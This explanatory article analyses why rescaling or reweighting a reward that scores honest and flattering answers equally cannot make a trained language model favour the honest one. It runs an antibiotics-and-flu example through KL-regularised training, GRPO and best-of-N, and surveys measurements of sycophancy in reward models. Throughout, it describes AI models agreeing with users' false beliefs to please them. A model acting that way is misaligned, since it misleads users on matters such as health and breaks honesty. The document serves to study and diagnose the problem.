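# Why reweighting an uninformative reward cannot separate honest from flattering answers

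## How models are trained on scored answers, and what honest and flattering mean here

Developers first train a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then adjust it to answer questions in a way people find useful. In much of this later training, people, programs or other models score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), drew wide attention when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

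One familiar side effect of training models on scored answers is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe or would like to hear. Raters can't always recognise whether an answer is true, so they sometimes score a pleasing false answer exactly as highly as an unwelcome true one. When that happens, the scores carry no information about which answer is true.

### From comparisons to a reward

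The standard method dates back to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the raw model on roughly 10,000 example answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Next, people compare answers to the same prompt (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts), and developers train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons to predict an answer's score. Finally, developers have the first model answer about 31,000 prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust the first model to raise the scores. Current systems use many more rounds and add other rewards, such as those from programs that check calculations, but they still use comparisons.

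Comparisons are practical because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, reproduce a pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. This case is easy because anyone can look the fact up, but even here the preference only shows that the rater judged one answer better than the other. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often incorrect, and that sometimes all the answers are wrong.

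To turn such choices into numbers, developers most often use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r(x, y) is the reward, a number scoring answer y on prompt x. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, their difference is 0 and each answer has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If one reward is higher by 1, that answer has a 73 percent chance of being chosen, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means searching for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

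Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so adding 100 to both leaves every predicted choice unchanged. This is why Liu and colleagues say that comparisons make only reward differences identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Suppose a neighbour sometimes mentions that Anna is three years older than her brother Ben. The age gap is identifiable from these remarks, but Anna's age isn't, however many times the neighbour repeats them. Finding her age would take a different kind of evidence, such as her birth certificate. Noise is a different problem. If the neighbour were sometimes off by a year in either direction, averaging many remarks would remove the error.

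### From a reward to behaviour

Take a user who has the flu, is sure that antibiotics will cure it and asks the model to confirm this. The user is wrong: antibiotics act on bacteria, and a virus causes flu. Suppose the model can do one of three things, with these probabilities before training on the reward begins, and that the rater does not know whether antibiotics work against flu:

| Answer | Probability before training | Reward |
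|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 0.27 | 2 |
| Agrees with the user | 0.63 | 2 |
| Says something unhelpful | 0.10 | 0 |

The correction and the agreement are both fluent and to the point, so the rater gives each a 2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this rater would pick either one over the unhelpful answer 88 percent of the time, and would be equally likely to pick the correction or the agreement when comparing those two. Rewards of 5, 5 and 3 would give the same probabilities, since the differences are the same. A prompt is tied when the reward gives its honest and flattering answers the same value, as it does here.

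The last step of the recipe changes the probabilities in the middle column. Developers could simply push for the highest reward, but the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what they want, and a model that chases it without restraint ends up exploiting its quirks. Lambert gives the example of models that repeat rare words because these happen to raise the score. So developers add a penalty for moving far from the starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal for each prompt x as finding the π that maximises

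E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL( π ‖ π_base )

The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability for each prompt. The base policy, π_base, is the policy before this stage of training, so here it is the middle column of the table. E[ r(x, y) ] is the average reward when the answers y come from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. To compute it, take for each answer the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities. The result is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows large when the new policy puts a lot of weight on answers that the base policy hardly ever gave. The number β, which is greater than 0, sets the strength of training. A large β makes the penalty cheap and lets the policy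 go further after reward. (Readers who move between sources should watch out here. In Lambert the letter β multiplies the penalty directly, so a larger β there holds the model closer to its starting point.)

With the numbers from the table, the base policy has an average reward of 1.8 and no penalty, so its total is 1.8. A second policy never gives the unhelpful answer, corrects the user with probability 0.30 and agrees with probability 0.70. Its average reward is 2 and its divergence from the base policy is about 0.105. At β = 1 its total is about 1.895, higher than the base policy's. At β = 0.5 the penalty doubles and the total is about 1.79, slightly lower than the base policy's. Weaker training would therefore make the unhelpful answer rarer without removing it.

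### Truthful, honest and flattering answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it says what the model believes is most likely true. The paper illustrates the difference with a football referee who has to rely on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. If they wrongly report a player offside and the referee, with no reason to doubt them, rules the player offside, the call is honest but not truthful.

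A call can also be truthful but dishonest. In a second version of the story, the referee believes that someone has bribed the linesmen, but their reports are perfect. They correctly report that a goal was good, and the referee is convinced that it was offside. Suppose we add that the home crowd wants the goal, and the referee lets it stand to keep them quiet. The call is truthful by luck, but it is dishonest because the referee believes it is wrong. It is also flattering, since a flattering answer endorses what the user believes or wants to hear even though it is false or the model believes it is false.

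An answer can therefore be both honest and flattering. A model that absorbed the misconception about antibiotics during its early training could honestly agree with the user, and the answer would still be flattering because it endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower, purely factual test. They count an answer as sycophantic when it agrees with a user's false stance, whether the user states it or implies it, for example by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. They don't count errors on prompts where the user signals no view. Agreement itself isn't the problem under either definition, since a model should agree with a user who is right.

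Writers on AI use "honesty" to mean different things. According to *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025), an influential 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues often equated it with giving accurate information. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) object that many tests of honesty actually measure how much a model knows. They asked models about a fact in neutral terms, asked again in a situation that gave the model a reason to say something false, and compared the answers. Across 27 models of the time, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to have lower honesty scores (−0.60).

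All of this assumes that a model takes things to be true or false in a sense that outsiders can identify, which is not always so. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a system assesses as true. Ren and colleagues therefore infer beliefs from behaviour. If a model answers consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, they treat that answer as its belief, and if its answers conflict, they record no belief. This seems good enough for antibiotics and flu, but less reliable for questions on which a model's answers depend on the wording.

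The definition of an honest answer is also fairly lenient, since it requires only the model's best guess. A flat "yes" from a model that is 55 percent sure would count as honest. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that the definition would have to change if the model were asked for its degree of confidence instead.

In the antibiotics example, assume the model answers correctly when someone asks in neutral terms whether antibiotics cure flu. The correction is then both truthful and honest, and the agreement is neither. But the base policy agrees more than twice as often as it corrects.

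### Two ways a tie can arise

Sometimes the evaluator, the person or program that scores the answers, cannot tell an honest answer from a flattering one. Suppose a model tells a user that it has checked the current medical guideline and that the user is right. A model that checked and a model that did not can write the same sentence. If the evaluator sees only the text, both answers get the same score, however expert and careful the evaluator is.

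In the antibiotics case, by contrast, the rater sees two clearly different answers but cannot tell which one is true. A doctor reading the same answers could tell immediately.

Friedl and colleagues call a fact latent for someone who does not observe it directly, and they give two examples. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until September 1846, when Johann Galle pointed a suitable telescope at it. Astronomers had already inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody had observed it as a planet. In the second example, a drone streams the readings of its laser range sensor to a human operator. The operator has the same data as the drone but cannot interpret it, so the shapes of the objects around the drone remain latent for the operator. Galle needed an instrument, while the operator needs the skill to interpret data that is already available. Similarly,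 to break a tie between two answers, an evaluator needs either access to a record of what the model did or the knowledge to judge the text.

A tie of the second kind is also easier to break, sometimes in favour of the wrong answer. Because the two texts differ, a warmer tone or a more confident phrase can sway a rater who has nothing better to go on. A rater who shares the user's mistake will prefer the wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest both as reasons why raters may come to favour agreement, and if they are right, an exact tie is a fairly mild version of the problem. Ties also don't always appear as ties in the data. Some rating forms have a "tie" button. Others, including the eight-point scale in some of Anthropic's early work, make the rater favour one answer, so a tie is visible only as a roughly even split over many judgements.

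Developers who notice flattery in a model can adjust its training in many ways without collecting new data. They can multiply the rewards, weight some prompts more than others, or train harder by raising β. These are all retuning, which is any change computed from the existing scores alone. Can any retuning of a reward that scores the honest and the flattering answer equally lead a model to favour the honest one? If not, what new information does a repair need, and how could anyone tell that it had worked?

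## Why rescaling or reweighting a tied reward leaves the answers tied

On a tied prompt, no retuning gives training a reason to favour the honest answer. The first half of the proof takes one line. Call the honest answer h and the flattering one f, and suppose that r(x, h) = r(x, f). A retuned reward r′ is some function g of the old score and, if the developers like, of the prompt:

r′(x, y) = g( r(x, y), x )

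The function has the same inputs for h and f, so it returns the same output. Both answers in the antibiotics example score 2. Squaring the scores makes them both 4, and tripling every score on medical prompts makes them both 6.

The scores stay tied after rescaling or reweighting. But training turns scores into probabilities, and in principle it could give different probabilities to two answers with equal scores. Whether it does depends on which policy is best under the training goal.

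### The best policy keeps the old odds

The goal, again, is to maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL( π ‖ π_base ). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out a short way to find the maximum. Multiply each base probability by e^(βr), then divide by whatever constant Z makes the results add up to 1:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Now solve this equation for r(x, y) and put the result back into the goal. Most of the terms cancel, and the goal becomes

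(1/β) · [ log Z(x) − KL( π ‖ π_β ) ]

Z does not depend on π, so the only thing left to improve is the divergence between π and π_β. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore π_β itself. Dividing its probability for h by its probability for f removes Z:

π_β(h | x) / π_β(f | x) = [ π_base(h | x) / π_base(f | x) ] · e^(β( r(x, h) − r(x, f) ))

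On a tied prompt the exponent is 0 whatever β is, so the last factor is 1 and the odds of honest to flattering are exactly what they were before training. For the antibiotics prompt, with rewards of 2, 2 and 0, the formula gives these shares:

| Strength of training | Corrects the user | Agrees with the user | Says something unhelpful | Corrections to agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0.270 | 0.630 | 0.100 | 3 to 7 |
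| β = 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.673 | 0.039 | 3 to 7 |
| β = 1 | 0.296 | 0.690 | 0.015 | 3 to 7 |
| β = 3 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.0003 | 3 to 7 |

At β = 1 this policy has a total of about 1.910, a little better than the 1.895 of the policy that never gave the unhelpful answer. Training raises flattering answers from 63 to almost 70 percent and corrections from 27 to almost 30 percent, both only at the expense of the unhelpful answer. A developer who counts only flattering answers or only corrections could mistake the increase for a change in honesty.

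GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the same ratio and check it in a small simulation. One of two equally rewarded answers started out 15 times as probable as the other, and it was still 15 times as probable after training. They set out to explain why trained models give such uniform answers and don't discuss honesty, but the same algebra applies. The ratio also stays the same if developers measure the divergence in the other direction, averaging over the base policy's answers instead of the new policy's. The formula for the best policy changes, but it still multiplies each base probability by a factor that depends only on the reward.

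If developers drop the penalty, the best policy is no longer unique. Always correcting the user, always agreeing, and any mixture of the two all earn an average reward of 2. Dymetman describes the goal as completely flat across these policies. Adding even a tiny penalty selects one of them, the base policy with the unhelpful answers deleted. The penalty therefore breaks the tie between policies by keeping the base policy's tendency, which here is to agree.

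### The usual adjustments

Multiplying every score by 3 is the same as raising β from 1 to 3, because the formula uses only the product of β and the score. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because Z cancels it. A less regular function, such as a cap on high scores, changes how far the unhelpful answer falls behind the other two, but not the tie between them. Negating the reward also preserves the tie. With rewards of −2, −2 and 0 at β = 1, the unhelpful answer rises to about 45 percent, while corrections fall to 16 percent and agreements to 38 percent, which is still a ratio of 3 to 7.

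Prompt weights change how much each prompt counts relative to the others. If developers count medical prompts five times as heavily, and the weight applies to both the reward and the KL penalty, the best policy for the antibiotics prompt does not change. If the weight applies only to the reward, it has the same effect as a larger β on that prompt. The KL coefficient, which multiplies the penalty, is 1/β, so the table already covers changes to it.

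Best-of-N selection skips training. The model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove that this also amounts to reweighting the base policy, with weights that depend on an answer's reward quantile, the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. Tied answers have the same quantile and therefore the same weight. With N = 4, the user gets an unhelpful answer only if all four are unhelpful, which happens once in 10,000 times. Otherwise the user gets one of the answers that scored 2, and if the program chooses among them at random, it picks corrections and agreements in the ratio 3 to 7. A program that always kept the shortest of the tied answers could shift that ratio, but it would be selecting for length, and a short answer may be false.

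Collecting more ratings of the same kind also fails to separate h from f if raters are indifferent between them. Unlike retuning, it adds new scores, but those scores only measure the indifference more precisely.

Small samples can hide the tie. Suppose 100 raters who can't tell which answer is true each choose between the correction and the agreement. The split will rarely be exactly 50 to 50, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to it will typically show a difference of about 0.2 between the two rewards, in either direction. At β = 3, a chance difference of 0.2 in favour of the correction would raise its share of the two answers to about 44 percent, and the same difference against it would lower its share to 19 percent. A developer who got the first result by chance might well believe that the training had worked. With 10,000 raters, the typical difference shrinks to about 0.02, and the odds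 return to roughly 3 to 7.

Averaging several reward models fitted to the same ratings has a similar effect. Developers sensibly do this to reduce the influence of any single model's quirks. If every model ties h and f, their average ties them too. If the models disagree by accident, averaging shrinks the accidental difference and brings the result closer to a tie.

### Training that compares answers within a group

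The derivation above concerns the best policy, and says nothing about how training gets there. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method developers use a lot for mathematics, shows what can happen on the way. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and the method gives answer i an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

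In a group of eight answers to the antibiotics prompt, the chance that none is unhelpful is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. Every reward in such a group is 2 and so is the average, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards contribute no gradient. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof of this and adds that the KL penalty, if there is one, is then the only thing still updating the model.

Equal rewards within a group are common. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models of several sizes on mathematics problems and found them throughout 28 to 45 percent of training batches. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports them in 58.77 percent of 16,882 training steps in one run, with the share rising as training went on. These ties arose because a program marked every answer in the group right or every answer wrong. The same arithmetic applies when honest and flattering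 answers tie, but these figures don't show how often that happens.

He and colleagues also restore the gradient by adding one or more invented rewards to the group before computing the average. If eight real answers score 2 and the invented reward is 1, each real answer's advantage becomes about 0.35 instead of 0. The method improved accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 4 to 6 percentage points, and it may well be useful there, where a reward of 1 means the answer is right. On the antibiotics prompt, however, it would reinforce corrections and agreements equally.

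The same push per answer is not the same push in total, however. Consider a group with five agreements, two corrections and one unhelpful answer. Each of the first seven gets an advantage of 0.38, but there are more than twice as many agreements as corrections, so training reinforces agreement more often. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised version of this, in which training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, with no KL penalty. Writing p for an answer's current probability and A for its reward minus the current average, they show that

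rate of change of log( p_f / p_h ) = p_f · A_f − p_h · A_h

At the start of the antibiotics example, the average reward is 1.8, so both A's are 0.2. The right-hand side is then 0.63 × 0.2 − 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.072, which is positive, so agreement's lead over correction grows. Under this equation, by the time the unhelpful answer has shrunk to 1 percent, agreement has risen to about 83 percent and correction has fallen to about 16 percent, well below where it began.

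The best policy under the penalised goal keeps the odds constant, but a real training run can produce a different policy. Some developers leave out the penalty, as He and colleagues did, following what they call standard practice. Even with a penalty, a model may be unable to represent the best policy exactly, and Dymetman argues that stronger training then tends to concentrate the model on a few top-scoring answers. But none of this makes the answers more honest. In the idealised version, the equation favours whichever answer was more probable at the start, so it would have favoured correction if the base policy had corrected the user 63 percent of the time.

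### Two worlds with the same scores

A developer might try many other procedures, but a more general argument covers them all.

In a hypothetical second world, antibiotics do cure flu, but everything that goes into training is the same. The user asks the same question, the base policy has the same probabilities, and the rater, who still has no idea whether antibiotics work, gives the same two texts a 2 each. In this world the text that agrees with the user is true and the text that contradicts the user is false. A procedure that works only from the scores has the same input in both worlds, so it must produce the same policy. If that policy contradicts the user in 30 percent of the cases where it gives one of the two answers, those answers are true 30 percent of the time in our world and 70 percent of the time in the other. Raising the first figure lowers the second by the same amount, so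 no such procedure can guarantee better than 50 percent in both worlds. Adding randomness to the procedure doesn't help, because the random choices have the same probabilities in each world.

This follows from a statistical result in lecture notes from UMass. For any test that tries to tell two possible worlds apart, the two error rates add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance. That distance is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any event in the data. If the data have the same distribution in both worlds, the distance is 0, so the error rates add up to at least 1.

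One could object that there is no world in which antibiotics cure flu, and that developers know this perfectly well. They do, and they can act on it, but then the information comes from the developers. The scores still don't contain it. The second world also needn't be imaginary. Another user has a bacterial throat infection and is sure that antibiotics will help, and this user is right. A rater who knows as little about throats as about flu again gives the agreement and the contradiction a 2 each. Two tables of scores are now identical, and the right response is to contradict one user and agree with the other. (The argument works for honesty as well as truth. Keep the scores and swap what the model believes.)

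Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for reward learning in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They call a data source ambiguous when different true objectives would have produced the same data, and they show that anything computed from the data inherits the ambiguity. They also point out that ambiguity is often harmless. Two equally accurate wordings of the same correction, for example, deserve the same score. A tie between honest and flattering answers is harmful because "prefer the true answer" and "prefer the agreeable answer" both fit the ratings but call for different behaviour.

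Exact ties are an extreme case, and information theory extends the argument to ratings that are merely poor. It measures uncertainty in bits. If T stands for which of the two answers is true, and each possibility has probability p, the uncertainty (or entropy) is

H(T) = −Σ p · log₂ p

When both answers are equally likely to be true, this is 1 bit. When one has a 90 percent chance, it is about 0.47 bits. The mutual information between T and the scores S is the average amount by which seeing the scores reduces the uncertainty:

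I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)

A doctor who gives the true answer the higher score 90 percent of the time reduces the uncertainty about which answer is true from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the doctor's scores carry 0.53 bits of information. The rater who gives both answers a 2, whichever is true, leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit, so those scores carry no information.

Now let O be anything a developer computes from the scores without consulting the truth again, such as a rescaled reward or an average of reward models. The data processing inequality states that

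I(T; O) ≤ I(T; S)

Tulsiani (2025) proves the inequality in a few lines in *Information and Coding Theory*. Because O is computed from the scores S, it adds no information about T once S is known, so H(T | S) = H(T | S, O). Removing the scores can't reduce the uncertainty about T, so H(T | S, O) ≤ H(T | O). Subtracting both sides from H(T) gives I(T; O) ≤ I(T; S). Processing the doctor's scores can therefore preserve or reduce their 0.53 bits of information about T, and processing the tied scores leaves 0 bits.

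The inequality doesn't apply to the base policy, which may have learned a good deal about antibiotics from pretraining text. The tied scores add nothing to that knowledge.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies the inequality to human feedback as a whole. People turn what they want into a judgment and then into a rating, and the rating can carry no more information about what they want than the narrower of these two steps lets through. Cao derives from this a minimum error rate that additional labels alone can't reduce. The result is weaker than it may sound, because the minimum is 0 with two candidate answers, and with 16 candidates and no information it is 75 percent, although blind guessing would be wrong 94 percent of the time. It also assumes the total amount of information is fixed. If many independent raters each know a little, their combined ratings can carry a lot, so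 more labels do help, but independent ratings that each carry 0 bits still carry none when combined.

### Which changes fall outside the proof

The proof covers prompts where the answers' scores are tied. When the scores differ, retuning changes the odds, sometimes enormously. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that, with a commonly used penalty, a score difference of 0.1 between two answers that started out equally likely would make the higher-scoring one 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

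The argument also concerns procedures that use only the scores and, at most, the prompt. A new function of the answer's text, such as a penalty for agreeing with the user, is a new signal and can separate the answers, though not necessarily in the right direction. Two proposals for making models' answers more varied show why. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of high-scoring answers that are rare under the base policy. On the antibiotics prompt at β = 1, this would raise the correction's reward from 2 to about 2.85, and corrections and agreements would each end up at about 49 percent. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the answer currently occurs, which would settle at 50 percent each. Both methods change the odds because they use the answers' probabilities as well as their scores. The change is an improvement for this user, but if the base policy had corrected the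 user 63 percent of the time and agreed 27 percent of the time, the same formulas would have made flattery more common.

Scores that carry no information on their own can also become informative when combined with other data. Suppose a rating form shows two answers in random order, and the log records only whether the rater clicked left or right. Even if the rater is a doctor, the clicks alone carry no information about which answer is true. Combined with a record of which answer was on which side, they show which answer the doctor chose, and that is evidence about which one is true. No processing of the clicks alone could replace that record.

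The formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately, but a real language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training it to correct users about capital cities, where raters can easily spot a mistake, may therefore also change what it tells the user with the flu. Only in this way might prompt weights help on a tied prompt. They might also make things worse, for instance if the users in the heavily weighted prompts are nearly always right and the model mostly learns to agree. Both answers to the antibiotics prompt score 2 in either case, so those scores don't steer the model towards either outcome.

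## How to measure whether a reward separates honest from flattering answers

In the antibiotics example the tie is easy to see, because both scores are in a table. With a real reward model, nobody knows in advance which prompts are tied. For questions with known answers, there is a fairly simple way to find out:

1. Collect questions with known answers.
2. Add a false belief to each one, as a user might ("I think the answer is yes").
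3. Write several answers that correct the user and several that agree, matched as closely as possible in length, tone and confidence.
4. Score them all, and subtract the average score of the corrections from the average score of the agreements.
5. Sort the prompts by this gap. A clearly negative gap favours honesty, a clearly positive gap favours flattery, and a gap near zero is a tie.

Strictly speaking, this compares truthful answers with flattering ones, so developers should also check that the model answers correctly when someone asks neutrally.

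Reward models output decimals, so exact ties are rare and step 5 needs a margin around zero. The margin should be at least as wide as the noise. With 64 answers of each kind, a gap smaller than about 0.35 standard deviations of the scores could easily be due to chance. The margin also depends on the penalty strength β used in training. At β = 1, a gap of 0.05 changes the odds of agreement over correction by about 5 percent. At β = 0.001, a common value that GX-Chen and colleagues considered, a gap of only 0.001 would multiply those odds by 2.7.

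The average gap over all prompts is a poor summary because it can make a reward look neutral when it isn't. Suppose half the prompts have a gap of +1 and half have a gap of −1, and the base policy agrees with the user in 70 percent of the cases where it either agrees or corrects. The average gap is zero, but training at β = 1 raises that share to 86 percent on the first half and lowers it to 46 percent on the second.

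The test also needs cases where the user is right, because a reward that penalized all agreement would score very well if every user in the test were wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, therefore recommends varying the user's position and measuring agreement and correctness separately.

### An early measurement and the trouble with matching

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and scored answers to them with the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. A flattering answer scored higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

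The 95 percent figure partly reflects poor matching. People wrote the bare corrections, which gave no details, while each flattering answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. The researchers did this deliberately to test how well corrections hold up against persuasive falsehoods, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of agreement. The 45 percent figure is a share of misconceptions and doesn't show a tie, because the gaps on individual misconceptions could be large in both directions.

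A test built from questions with well-known answers will probably make a reward look better than it is on obscure questions. Well-known answers are the easiest to test, but raters are also most likely to get them right. Sharma and colleagues also showed the answers to crowd-workers who couldn't look anything up, and these raters chose the correction less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

### A tilt towards agreement on 30 to 40 percent of prompts

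Shapira and colleagues ran the procedure on a larger scale, using questions from the test set that Sharma and colleagues published. In some prompts the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others the model has already answered and the user objects, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The answers supporting the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer.

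So the reward favored correction on most prompts. The researchers sorted prompts only by the sign of the gap, so it is unclear how many were close to a tie. If every prompt were tied, noise alone would give about half of them a positive gap.

The two instructions may also have produced answers that differ in style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap could come from a more encouraging or assertive tone, and they did not control for length. Some prompts are also unsuitable. In one example from the paper, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no factual error to correct.

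They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to new answers from a different model. As N grew, flattery became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on prompts with a negative gap. This is good evidence that a gap measured on staged answers carries over to answers a model generates itself. The evidence about training is weaker because they had only one comparison, in which a model flattered more after reinforcement learning than before it.

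### When a gap changes behaviour

Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. For the best policy under the penalised goal, Shapira and colleagues prove that

P_β(A = 1) − P_base(A = 1) = Cov( A, e^(βr) ) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base policy's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the rest. If p is the base probability of agreeing, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) for agreeing answers and for all others, the change is equal to

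p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

For the antibiotics prompt at β = 1, this is 0.63 × 0.37 × (7.39 − 5.66) / 6.75, or about 0.06, which is the rise from 63 to 69 percent in the earlier table. The covariance is positive even though the correction and the agreement receive the same reward, because "all others" includes the unhelpful answer. A positive covariance therefore shows that training will make agreement more common, but not that the reward favours flattery over honesty. Testing whether it does requires a comparison that leaves out unhelpful answers, which the 64 deliberate corrections were meant to provide.

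Because of the factor p(1 − p), a gap changes the agreement rate less when the base policy already strongly favors one kind of answer. If the only possible answers are corrections and agreements, a gap of 1 at β = 1 raises an agreement rate of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises a rate of 1 percent to only 2.7 percent.

When training is weak, the average rewards alone determine whether agreement becomes more or less common. Strong training gives more weight to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose every agreement scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreements then average 1 and corrections 0.5. At β = 0.2 training makes agreement more common, but at β = 1 it makes correction more common, because m₀ is then 15.7 and m₁ only 2.7. It therefore helps to compute m₁ and m₀ at the β the developers intend to use, as well as the average gap.

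Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap back to the people who compared the answers. Take one agreeing and one correcting answer, and let P be the probability that raters pick the agreeing one. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of

log( P / (1 − P) )

over all such pairs, weighted by how often the base policy gives each answer. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is unlimited data, this statistic equals the average reward gap.

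Counting wins instead can mislead. Suppose 90 percent of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent are so crude that they win only 1 percent of the time. Raters then pick the agreeing answer in 54 percent of pairs overall. But the statistic, the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, is about −0.09 because a few lopsided losses outweigh many narrow wins. The reward model will therefore score corrections higher on average.

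Real raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the paper allows for some error. If the fitted model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, and all the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, a statistic above about 0.22 still guarantees a gap in favour of agreement. A statistic of 0.22 corresponds to raters picking the agreeing answer about 55.5 percent of the time.

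### Newer reward models and newer data

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led a widely used ranking. They kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no view, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the reward models scored the user's wrong answer above the correct one on 24 to 63 percent of these questions. Because of how the questions were selected, the figure would have been zero without the suggestion, so this is stronger evidence that the user's opinion itself changes the score.

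One reward model favored the user's suggestion 99.6 percent of the time when it was correct and 58 percent of the time when it was wrong. For another, the rates were 96 and 24 percent. The second model separates true from false much better, but the first would look slightly better in a test that used only correct suggestions.

When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. A cautious correction may therefore lose to a confident agreement for reasons that have little to do with flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that sycophancy and length are statistically associated in models' answers. Both findings are reasons to match the answers carefully in step 3.

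Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked at the human comparisons instead. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they used a language model to grade how far answers in three datasets validated the user's claims. The margin below is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one, in percentage points.

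| Dataset | Equally validating answers | Overall margin | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowd-workers) | 39.6% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users voting on a public site) | 51.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 69.8% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall margins are small, and part of them is harmless, since validating a valid claim is the right thing to do. But the Chatbot Arena average hides a strong preference for validation on invalid moral claims, and the near-zero average for Community Alignment hides margins of opposite signs. (The second column counts pairs in which the two answers were equally validating, so it doesn't show how often raters were indifferent between honesty and flattery.)

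The Chatbot Arena result fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they are then likely to believe the mistake it contains. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the result supports the conjecture only weakly.

Inspecting the comparisons can also miss a problem. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. When exactly one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the preferred one only 10.6 percent of the time. Yet training on these comparisons increased how often the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, from 12 to 32 percent.

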